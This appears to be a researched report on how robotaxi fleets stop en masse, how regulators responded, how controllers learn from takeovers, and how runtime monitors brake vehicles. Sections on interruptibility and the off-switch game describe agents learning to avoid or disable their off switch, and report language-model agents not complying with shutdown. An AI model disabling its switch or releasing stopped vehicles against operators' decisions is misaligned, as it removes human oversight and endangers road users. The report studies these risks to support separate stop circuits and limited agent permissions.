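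The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several cars ran out of charge, and KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) adds that tow trucks had to remove some of them. A car with a flat battery can neither pull over nor drive on, even if all its software works, and a police officer who gets in cannot drive it away. Engineers who rely on the car driving to a safe place therefore need to reserve enough charge for the trip, including an hour or two in a queue.

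Waymo replied that its cars had successfully served other large events, including the football World Cup and the National Basketball Association's All-Star Weekend. This suggests that crowds alone don't make the system fail, but it doesn't show what happens when the only exit is full.

### When every car stops together

A stopped car usually inconveniences a few hundred people. Other drivers go around it, and a crew removes it. When many cars stop at once, the harm grows faster than the number of cars, because the same crews have to remove them all and one stopped car can block the detour around another.

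Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each crew needs half an hour to clear a car. If 100 cars break down on different days, each blocks the road for half an hour, for a total of 50 hours. If all 100 stop at 9 p.m., the crews clear ten every half-hour and finish at 2 a.m. Each car then blocks the road for an average of 2 hours 45 minutes, for a total of 275 hours. The actual total would be higher, because the crews would have to drive through the congestion the cars had caused.

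The same event can also overload everything else the cars share, such as remote staff, phone lines and mobile data. A safety case that multiplies the chance of one car stopping by the harm of one stopped car leaves this out. TechNode (2026) reports a similar criticism after Wuhan, when industry analysts suspected that the "safe stop" had not adequately allowed for the effect of large-scale failures on traffic.

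Human drivers also cause jams, but they rarely all fail at once. Cars in a fleet can, because they run the same software version, use the same maps and often depend on the same servers. One faulty update, expired security certificate or mistaken command can affect all of them within minutes. A smaller jam can start with a single car. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first of several robotaxis in a line gets confused, those behind it stop too and block the road.

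A fleet-wide kill switch adds another way for stopping to cause danger. It is still worth having in case, for example, an update makes cars run red lights. But the person who uses it needs to know where the cars are and what each will do when it receives the command. DARPA could stop every robot at its 2007 race because the course was closed and staff were waiting, whereas cars in Wuhan drive on open streets.

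### What regulators did

Authorities responded mainly by restricting fleets, not by changing how cars stop. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April 2026, as Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported on 29 April. According to EFE, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start test projects or expand to new cities, and three government bodies demanded a full safety review. The review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities were issuing licences again.

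This response was proportionate in one way, since it kept a possible common fault from spreading while letting other companies' existing cars keep running. It would have been more useful if the authorities had published their findings, because other fleets may have the same weakness and their engineers cannot check for it without knowing the cause.

Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes a July 2026 letter to robotaxi developers from Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the American regulator NHTSA. Morrison described a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". NHTSA planned to meet the developers by the end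 of the year to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers if they did not fix the problem.

A firefighter can use a kill switch to keep a car from driving over a hose, but the switch can't move a stopped car out of an ambulance's way. Emergency crews also need a way to move the car. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in Congress would make companies responsible for telephone hotlines and for training emergency crews, which should make it easier both to hold a car still and to move it.

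### What counts as a bad stop under the UN rules

In April 2026, during the drafting of the UN rules, SAE proposed a change to the text on which failures manufacturers must report. As its explanation shows, the regulation requires a report when a car fails to make a needed risk-reducing stop, but this heading does not cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. The regulation also does not define "unsafe stop location".

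Under a literal reading of the reporting rule, a car that makes a controlled stop in the fast lane of an elevated road has completed its fallback and so has not failed, even if a hundred cars do the same. A collision might still be reportable under another heading, but the authority would not hear about the near misses, which are the evidence it needs to correct the design before someone dies.

The practical argument for SAE's narrower reading is that if makers had to report every stop in a poor place, with no definition of "poor place", one company might report thousands of ordinary stops beside double-parked vans and another none, making the figures useless. This is a reason to write a definition, which could combine the speed limit, the distance from which approaching drivers can see the car, and how long it stays there.

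The negotiators also had to decide how much a car may hold up other traffic. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) approved of the draft's requirement that automated vehicles avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow, but the word "unreasonable" is open to interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which normal interactions do not break the rule, even if others have to adjust their speed. Its examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming vehicles.

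The British wording sensibly protects cautious cars from absurd complaints, but it settles only the easy cases. A car that stands in a lane for two hours has clearly gone beyond normal interaction, but two minutes at a dark traffic light is harder to judge. The number of cars also matters. Type approval examines one vehicle type at a time, so an assessor could find each car's wait reasonable without considering the effect of 500 waiting together.

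### Getting the cars out of the road

The most direct remedy is to give each car the means to reach a safe place after a fault. China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, is a step towards this. It sets requirements for when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The news portal's commentary describes a near-final draft that is more specific, requiring the car to choose a reasonable response with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Cars built this way would not all stop in their lanes because a server had failed.

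This will not help with every fault. A car whose main computer has crashed needs a second one, with its own power supply and at least a few sensors, to reach the kerb. The backup adds cost and also needs approval, but its task is much easier than the main controller's. It drives slowly for perhaps a few hundred metres, and a tester can stage that manoeuvre many times.

Operators can also stop a fleet in stages. They could first block new trips, then have each car set down its passengers and park, and brake in lane only those cars that fail to comply. Cars on fast roads would continue to the next exit. This keeps dangerous cars moving for longer. Letting 1,000 cars drive for another 15 minutes, for example, adds 250 hours of driving. If stopping them in lane led to collisions at the rate suggested by the Wuhan reports, about 30 cars would be hit. An immediate stop would therefore result in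 fewer collisions only if the fault caused more than about one every eight hours of driving. A fault that bad is possible, but operators would probably notice it quickly. This rough comparison ignores how severe the collisions are, and operators should lean towards an immediate stop if the fault threatens pedestrians.

Some cars will still need people to fetch them. Shanghai's testing rules of October 2026 require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of language models that does not claim to be authoritative. The requirement is clear and measurable for a single breakdown, but a company could meet it for 100 simultaneous breakdowns only with a very large standby crew. Companies therefore also need a plan for which cars to clear first, and those on elevated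 roads, on tram tracks and outside fire stations are obvious candidates.

Police and firefighters are often nearer to a stopped car than the company's staff. Another British proposal for the UN guidance covers instructions from roadside officials, such as an order to pull over or move out of the way. A maker could comply by letting someone intervene remotely or by letting the official drive the car. Letting the official drive works even if the fleet's data link is down, but not if the car has no steering wheel. Such a car would need a simple plug-in controller or a way to be pushed.

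Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy cars at major events. An authority could test that readiness in a traffic simulator by switching off the signals in one district or cutting the link to every car, then measuring how many lanes are blocked, for how long, and how late an ambulance arrives. The company could then run a night-time exercise in which 20 real cars receive a stop command and its crews have to clear them.

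Companies might object that no exercise can reproduce every unusual evening, and that their cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary ones. Waymo's figures support the second point, and an occasional traffic jam may be acceptable in exchange for fewer injuries. But the exercise is cheap compared with running a fleet, and it tests what happens when all the cars stop at once, which almost never occurs in millions of ordinary miles.

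## How a learned controller responds to being switched off

When a person stops or takes over an automated car, the car usually records what happened. Developers may train the next version of the controller on the recording, so each use of the switch can change how later versions drive. If the training method is poor, the next version may give people fewer reasons to intervene without being any safer.

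### What an intervention teaches

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an end-to-end controller on takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. When a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. The team collected 11,162 usable recordings. Just over a third of the takeovers involved navigation, such as a missed right turn, a third involved lane changes, and 22 per cent involved obstacles.

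The simplest way to use a recording is to train the network to copy the path the car took, including the person's correction. But people often correct late. If a driver brakes a second too late for the pedestrian behind the parked van, a network that copies the recording learns to do the same. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and copying them teaches the network to abandon manoeuvres that were fine.

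Ren's team moved the human corrections earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, added variations of the controller's own plans, and trained a second network to score these candidates. A candidate replaced the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher. The researchers reconstructed 587 difficult scenes in a simulator. The original controller got through 70.9 per cent of them, a version trained to copy the recordings 75.3 per cent, and the version trained on the improved targets 81.6 per cent. Copying the recordings made the controller slightly worse when another car cut in. The other traffic followed its recorded path whatever the tested car did, so the gains on a real road may differ.

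Developers can also treat the intervention as a penalty. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, a number that the developers define. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. They argue that it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision doesn't show the controller how to avoid that situation. In tests with robots rather than cars, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that copy corrections. It relies on people intervening mainly when the controller performs badly.

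Penalising only interventions can reward the more dangerous controller. Suppose two versions each drive past 10,000 parked vans, and each intervention loses one point. Version A brakes visibly late 20 times, and the safety driver steps in each time before anyone is hurt. Version B drives past smoothly at 50 km/h, and twice hits a pedestrian who steps out too close for anybody to react. Even if the safety driver takes over after both collisions, version B scores −2 and version A scores −20. Developers therefore need a separate and much larger penalty for collisions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, also warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

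A controller can also reduce interventions by avoiding difficult driving. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of road by rewarding the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. They acknowledged that a car trained this way might avoid harder manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. They also gave the safety driver an "undo" command to delete runs that ended for reasons other than bad driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road.

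*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this sorting for robotaxis. Its program checks whether another road user did something rare in the controller's training. If not, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it. This keeps needless takeovers from making the controller too cautious, but it works less well for a controller whose outputs vary. Such a controller can fail in a situation that was common in training, and the program would then discard the evidence of that failure.

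### What the recording leaves out

A recording can't show what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. One driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

Waymo tries to fill this gap with simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles. Each time an operator took over, engineers used the software version that had been driving to simulate the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether that person would have avoided the collision.

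More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones, and five of the eight most severe events occurred only in simulation. A review of only the real collisions would have missed most of the evidence about how the controller drives alone.

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because people's reactions are hard to model. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) covers the same kind of question for only about a second after the car's action changes, because other road users have little time to respond in that period. If the controller's planner uses random draws, engineers also have to rerun each takeover many times with different seeds, as they would a staged test.

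There is also no recording of the right action in the moments before a takeover, because the person had not yet acted. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that controllers trained only on what follows a takeover keep small safety margins. Its controller produces a short text as well as a path, so the researchers labelled the second before each takeover with a written warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. In a simulator, the average time to collision was about 12 per cent longer than with an earlier controller of the same type.

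### How interruption changes what a robot learns

Interruptions can teach a program to avoid them, even without a deliberate penalty. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes fetched. If the robot could reach its own switch, it might learn to disable the switch instead, because every trip would then earn 1.

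Orseau and Armstrong propose recording an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. The training data then show that the robot went outside and chose to stop. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

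Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Going outside earns nothing in itself, so r is 0. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning's target for going outside is about 1 in any weather, because carrying a box is still the best next action even when a person makes the robot stop. Sarsa's target is about 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles near 0.5, below the 0.6 for staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a slightly modified Sarsa that, when a person interrupts, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

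*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Q-learning's behaviour as a kind of ignorance, because the program learns as if it will always act optimally in the future. The mathematical guarantee applies only when there are a finite number of situations and the learner keeps trying every action in each of them, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly rather than through a table of values. Gao and colleagues use such a method in their final training stage.

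Indifference to interruption also isn't always desirable. Kendall and colleagues used a relative of Q-learning, but a takeover ended the run and all further reward, so their car learned to avoid takeovers. They intended this, because takeovers were the car's only information about bad driving. The next version of a controller should learn from a safety driver stopping a car that is drifting towards the kerb, but not from a police officer stopping it to let a parade pass. Developers can only distinguish these cases if the log includes the reason for each stop. *Physical AI* recommends logging the trigger, the action the controller proposed, the action the vehicle carried out and the outcome.

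### The off-switch game

Other research looks for conditions under which a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues model a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

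Suppose a delivery vehicle reaches a barrier and could drive around it. With probability 0.6 the barrier is left over from finished roadworks, and driving around it is worth +10. With probability 0.4 people are still working behind it, and driving around it is worth −10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drive around it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
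| Wait for a person who errs with probability e | 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e | 6 − 10e |

If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is best because they stop only the harmful manoeuvres. If the person is fallible, waiting is better than acting only when e, the chance that they are wrong, is below 0.4. If they are wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, which is less than acting, and under the model the vehicle would serve them better by disabling the switch.

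The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the manoeuvre is harmful. When a good and a bad outcome are equally large, the robot gains from waiting only if the person errs less often than the robot would by going ahead. The limit therefore falls as the robot becomes more certain. A robot that is 99 per cent sure gains from waiting only if the person is wrong less than once in 100 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty has a reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person. They argue, for example, that if an automated car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

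On a road, a crash does far more harm than a completed manoeuvre does good. Suppose a manoeuvre is safe in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, but a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a completed manoeuvre is good. Waiting is then best if the person errs less than about half the time. Even a very good controller can therefore have a reason to defer to a mediocre supervisor, provided that its developers have given crashes the right weight and there is time to wait.

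### Objections to the result

The model assumes a robot that already tries to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building one is a difficult open problem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning, or may be unsure that the person's decision will reveal what people prefer.

Private information weakens the result too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the agent and the person each see only part of the situation, the agent may have an incentive to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. At the barrier, for example, the vehicle's lidar might show an empty road where a remote operator sees only a dark picture. The operator would sensibly stop the vehicle, but the vehicle would gain nothing by waiting for that decision. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026),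 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that an agent may prefer to disable the switch if it can later learn from another source what the person's decision would have told it, and then decide what to do.

The most important objection for certification is that a programming error in the agent's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows. An authority would therefore have to check that whole model before relying on the switch. Carey argues for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly.

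### Path planners and general-purpose agents

Most of this theory doesn't describe today's driving controllers. The one that Ren and colleagues trained takes in images from seven cameras, lidar data and the car's own motion. Ten times a second, it produces 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and picks one. It has no input that shows whether a stop button exists and no output that could disable one, so it can't represent the switch or plan to protect itself from it.

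Such a controller can still make the switch less useful. If training removes the visible hesitation that used to precede a mistake, safety drivers lose their warning and press the switch too late. This can happen when the training method counts interventions but misses some failures, even if the controller has no goal.

Using a language model for driving does not by itself change much about how a controller responds to being switched off. The controller in Gao and colleagues' study contains a small language model, but it receives a camera image, the car's speed and route instructions, and returns a short text and a path. *XMind* (2026) describes a driving agent that stores its evaluations of alternative actions and retrieves them on later drives. If an agent's memory also included past stops, those stops could influence what the agent does next.

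The theory would apply more directly to a general-purpose agent that runs a vehicle or a fleet as one of its tasks. Such an agent might read operators' messages, restart vehicles and change software settings. If it were told to finish all deliveries by six o'clock, it could treat a stopped van as an obstacle and send the command that releases it. In recent experiments, some language-model agents did not comply when told to shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026) extends these experiments with new tests. The agents work with software, not cars, so the results are little guide to how often a vehicle would be affected, but they are a good reason not to depend on an agent's cooperation.

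For both kinds of system, the stop path must not pass through the controller or any agent that directs it. A separate stop circuit is the kind of small, verified module that Carey has in mind. An agent that manages vehicles should also not have permission to release a stopped vehicle, change how many missing heartbeat messages the car tolerates, or edit the record of interventions.

When a retrained controller makes its mistakes more smoothly, the safety driver gets less warning, even if the kill switch has a separate circuit. Earlier measurements of how often safety drivers stop the car in time may therefore no longer hold, even though the switch has not changed. After each retraining, makers should stage failures typical of the new version and measure this rate again.

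## Automatic monitors that stop the vehicle without a person

A runtime monitor can brake without waiting for a safety driver to notice a retrained controller's mistake. It checks each command from the controller before the command reaches the motor, brakes or steering. If a command would violate a limit, the monitor blocks it and a backup controller takes over, usually to brake.

This design appeals to engineers because they need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the hardware both rely on. Verification takes so much work that the verified part has to be small. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the example of an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

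### One cycle of checking

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h and the controller has failed to detect it. The monitor has its own radar and runs ten times a second. In each cycle, the controller proposes an acceleration, in this case zero. The monitor reads the car's speed and the gap to the nearest object ahead, then calculates whether the car could still stop if the monitor let this command through and had to brake at the next check. It can accept the command only while

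gap > v × t + v²/2a

where v and a are the speed and deceleration, as in the formula for the kill switch, and t is the monitor's total delay.

The delay includes the 0.1 seconds until the next check and the time the brakes take to respond. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated a delay of 0.3 seconds between an acceleration command and their vehicle's response. With a total delay of 0.4 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit at 50 km/h is 5.56 + 13.78 = 19.3 metres.

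At a gap of 20 metres, the monitor accepts the command. By the next check the gap is 18.6 metres, so the backup system applies the brakes, and the car stops a little over half a metre short of the queue. If the engineers had forgotten to allow for the time between checks, they would have set the limit at 17.9 metres. The monitor would then have accepted the command at 18.6 metres and braked at 17.2, and the car would have hit the queue at about 11 km/h.

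At 50 km/h, an alert person who takes 1.5 seconds to press a kill switch needs about 40 metres to stop the car, twice as much as the monitor. The monitor would still not prevent a collision with the pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, but it would cut the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 28. To prevent the collision, it would also have to enforce a limit of 43 km/h beside parked vans.

### The boundary between two controllers

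The 19.3-metre limit is a simple case of the switching rule in the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. As Chow and colleagues explain, Simplex runs a high-performance controller in parallel with a simple, carefully verified one. Designers define a safe region, which contains the states that break no limit, and a smaller recovery region inside it, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The simple controller takes over at the edge of the recovery region. A car 10 metres from the queue at 50 km/h is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but it has passed the 19.3-metre limit and left the recovery region.

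The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex, and a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Engineers can prove mathematically that the backup will succeed from anywhere in the recovery region, whatever the main controller does, so the proof holds even for a learned controller whose outputs vary. But it assumes that the measured state is correct. This assumption is harder to meet for a car, which has to detect whether a person is in front of it, than for an aircraft, which can measure its speed and altitude with instruments.

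### When the car ahead is moving

If the object ahead is a moving car, it will also travel some distance before it stops. The monitor can subtract that distance:

gap > v × t + v²/2a − u²/2b

Here u is the speed of the car ahead and b is the hardest it might brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, uses a more cautious version, which Forrai and colleagues set out. This version assumes that the following car accelerates as hard as it can during the delay and then brakes only gently, while the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and treats a situation as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

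The assumed braking rates make a large difference. In the table, both cars travel at 50 km/h, the delay is 0.4 seconds and the car ahead can brake at 9 metres per second squared.

| Assumption about the following car | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Holds its speed during the delay, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 8.6 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 10.4 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 22.0 m |

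Other drivers will often cut into a 22-metre gap in city traffic, and the monitor would then have to slow the car again. An 8.6-metre gap avoids this but is too short on a wet road.

RSS rests on a mathematical proof that no collision happens if every road user follows the rules. The proof covers positions and speeds, but not how a car measures them. Forrai's team simulated a takeover in which the car ahead braked harder than the car behind. The backup took control when the gap fell below the limit, and the cars did not collide. However, the team left the reaction time out of the formula after adding a program that compensates for the delay when controlling the car. Such a program can make the control smoother, but it can't make the brakes respond sooner, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the switching logic than for the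 distance limit.

### Evidence from the controller

A monitor with its own lidar has trouble in snow because the laser also reflects off the flakes. If it brakes whenever a few nearby points appear, it will brake for snow. If it requires many points, it may miss a motorcycle. Software can filter out the snow, but adding it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

Chow and colleagues, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leave the filtering to the main controller. With each proposed action, the controller sends the monitor a certificate containing lidar points selected as evidence that the lane is clear. The lidar unit signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can choose among the points but can't invent any. Each point shows that the laser reached it without hitting anything on the way. The monitor only has to check that the points are far enough away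 and cover the lane without large gaps. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the points from it, a gap remains and the monitor rejects the certificate.

The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with paper confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the certificates when only confetti was ahead and rejected them when the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor's code was 82 lines long, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part of the work.

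With one setting, the monitor could guarantee that there were no obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, it could rule out only those wider than 90 centimetres. At that distance it could rule out a car, but not a motorcycle or most pedestrians. The lidar's scan lines were also far enough apart vertically to miss a thin horizontal barrier, and the monitor could not tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

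The team also built a monitor that checks whether the lane lines the controller reports are parallel, are the right distance apart and match bright edges in the camera image. On recordings from cars driven with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors. It also rejected lanes when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the team considered too slow for a production car.

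Chow's team assumes that the designers can explain why the controller's actions are safe, and contrasts this with end-to-end learning. A maker could still use the lidar certificate with an end-to-end controller by adding a separate program to select the points. That program could be as complex as necessary, because the monitor checks the points, not how the program chose them.

### Choosing a stop and ending it

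After a monitor detects a problem, the vehicle must still choose how to stop. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a supervisor program that makes this choice for a research vehicle at KTH, a university in Stockholm. If the GPS fails or the vehicle can't find a path, the supervisor starts a safe-stop planner. The planner has a library of stopping manoeuvres that engineers calculated in advance. It discards any that would hit an obstacle and picks the best of the rest, preferably one that ends outside the traffic lanes. If the planner fails, the supervisor applies the emergency brake.

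Krook's team wrote seven requirements in a logical notation for what must always, or eventually, be true. One is that the vehicle must always eventually come to rest. Another allows an emergency stop only after an error has occurred and the safe-stop planner has failed. The team then ran SPIN, a program that searches every state a model can reach. The search took 247 seconds and found no violations. To check the model itself, the team also gave SPIN the false claim that the vehicle never reaches its destination, which SPIN disproved in 0.6 seconds.

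The team then caused a GPS failure during a simulated drive and a real one, and the vehicle stopped at the side of the road both times. The proof covers only the supervisor's choices, and it holds only if the other components behave as modeled. The emergency brake, for instance, must always work. Krook and colleagues leave hazard detection to later research, so the supervisor would not react to a pedestrian whom the perception software misses.

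Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, add a remote operator who decides what happens after the stop. Their "dependability cage", a monitor for a driverless parcel van, uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone in front of it. If too many lidar points fall inside the zone, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the operator. It also stops if the camera image loses sharpness, for example when leaves cover the lens.

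The operator looks at the live sensor data and chooses what to do. If a dustbin is partly blocking the road, the operator can switch the van to a limited mode with a shorter safety distance and watch it drive past. If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until the person has gone. If a lens is covered, the operator asks somebody nearby to clean it. The van returns to full automation only when the operator allows it.

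The team tried this on a one-eighth-scale car in a laboratory and on a full-size electric vehicle on a test track. The handovers worked, but the team judged the results qualitatively and published no failure rates. On the track, the vehicle drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second, and the monitor requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Taken literally, this is too late even at the lowest speed, from which firm braking takes 1.8 metres. The logic that switches between driving modes is simple enough for a search like the one Krook's team ran, but the article reports no results from one.

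The limited mode also lets a remote operator relax the monitor's limit. This is reasonable when the vehicle is moving past a dustbin at walking pace, but designers should set a minimum distance that no operator can reduce.

### The monitor also has to see

All these designs must detect what is in front of the vehicle, and recognising pedestrians reliably usually takes machine learning. The monitor may then contain the same kind of unverified software it is supposed to guard against. Chow and colleagues describe a conflict between three properties a monitor should have. It should be verifiable, meaning small enough to prove correct; honest, meaning it intervenes only when necessary; and sound, meaning it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't have all three, because being both honest and sound requires perception too complex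 to verify.

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, for example, may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't sound. RSS can be both honest and sound, but it isn't verifiable because it uses the car's full perception software.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the same distinction but call monitors "guards". They consider a guard assured if engineers can justify strong confidence in it by conventional means, which rules out machine learning in its perception or decisions. They point out that proposals such as RSS check the controller's actions against the same list of objects that the controller uses. If that list omits a pedestrian, the guard misses the pedestrian too. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but for several seconds failed to predict that she was crossing. A distance rule that relied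 on those predictions would probably have let the car drive on.

### How much trust a simple guard can remove

One reply is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler task. The controller has to identify whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian and predict where it is likely to move, while a guard may need only to detect that something solid is there and keep a generous safety margin around it. This would help in many cases where the controller mislabels an object. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that different sensors should improve safety, but warn that it is hard to produce convincing evidence that the simpler perception is more trustworthy.

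Makers can also make narrower safety claims. A conventional navigation system can check that a drone stays within a permitted area, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The safety of people outside that area then doesn't depend on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest that an automated shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track. On an ordinary street, a maker might claim that "the car will not hit a large solid object straight ahead at up to 30 km/h". Engineers may be able to verify this with radar and conventional software. The claim is useful, but it doesn't cover a child who runs in from the side.

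Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on side-on collisions at junctions. They also mention a study that needed 37 categories to classify human drivers' crashes. But they report the view that the variety of causes matters less in the last second before a crash, because the vehicle can then only brake or swerve. A small set of conventional guards might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that the guards always choose the right response.

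Adding guards may make interventions more frequent, and an emergency stop is a crude intervention. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits while it keeps operating, and a third shuts it down. In a car, the second layer could use AI to change lanes or slow down early, and a conventional guard would brake only if this failed. If the controller creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours and the AI layer resolves 95 per cent of these situations, the conventional guard has to brake once every 20,000 hours. Nobody has to prove that the AI layer is reliable, because its main purpose is to make emergency stops acceptably rare.

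Bloomfield and Rushby also consider using different guards for different conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway guard could use conventional camera software to look further ahead and reduce speed. A separate detector would select the guard, and engineers would have to verify that detector too. They compare the designs by argument and don't report how well any of them worked on a road. They conclude that the designs with a conventional backup guard are the most credible, but only for hazards that the guard can detect.

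### Shared failures and false alarms

Suppose the controller fails to brake for 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the monitor also misses 1 in 10,000. If the failures are independent, as Forrai and colleagues assume in their reliability formulas for duplicated systems, both miss only 1 pedestrian in 100 million. But if the monitor also fails in 5 per cent of the cases in which the controller fails, perhaps because the pedestrian is lying in the road, both miss 1 in 200,000 (1/10,000 × 1/20), which is 500 times as many.

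Bloomfield and Rushby call the multiplication simplistic because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They see no practical way to prove that failures are independent, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they are. A maker could, for example, collect recordings in which the controller failed and run the monitor on them. If the monitor caught all of 59 independent failures, the maker could claim at 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of such failures. This test would be much more informative than running the monitor on thousands of easy scenes.

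False alarms are the other drawback. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 360 million checks in 10,000 hours of driving. Suppose the car needs the monitor once in that time, and one check in 10 million gives a false alarm. The monitor then brakes needlessly 36 times for each real emergency. If one needless stop in 50 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes about 0.7 collisions for each one it prevents.

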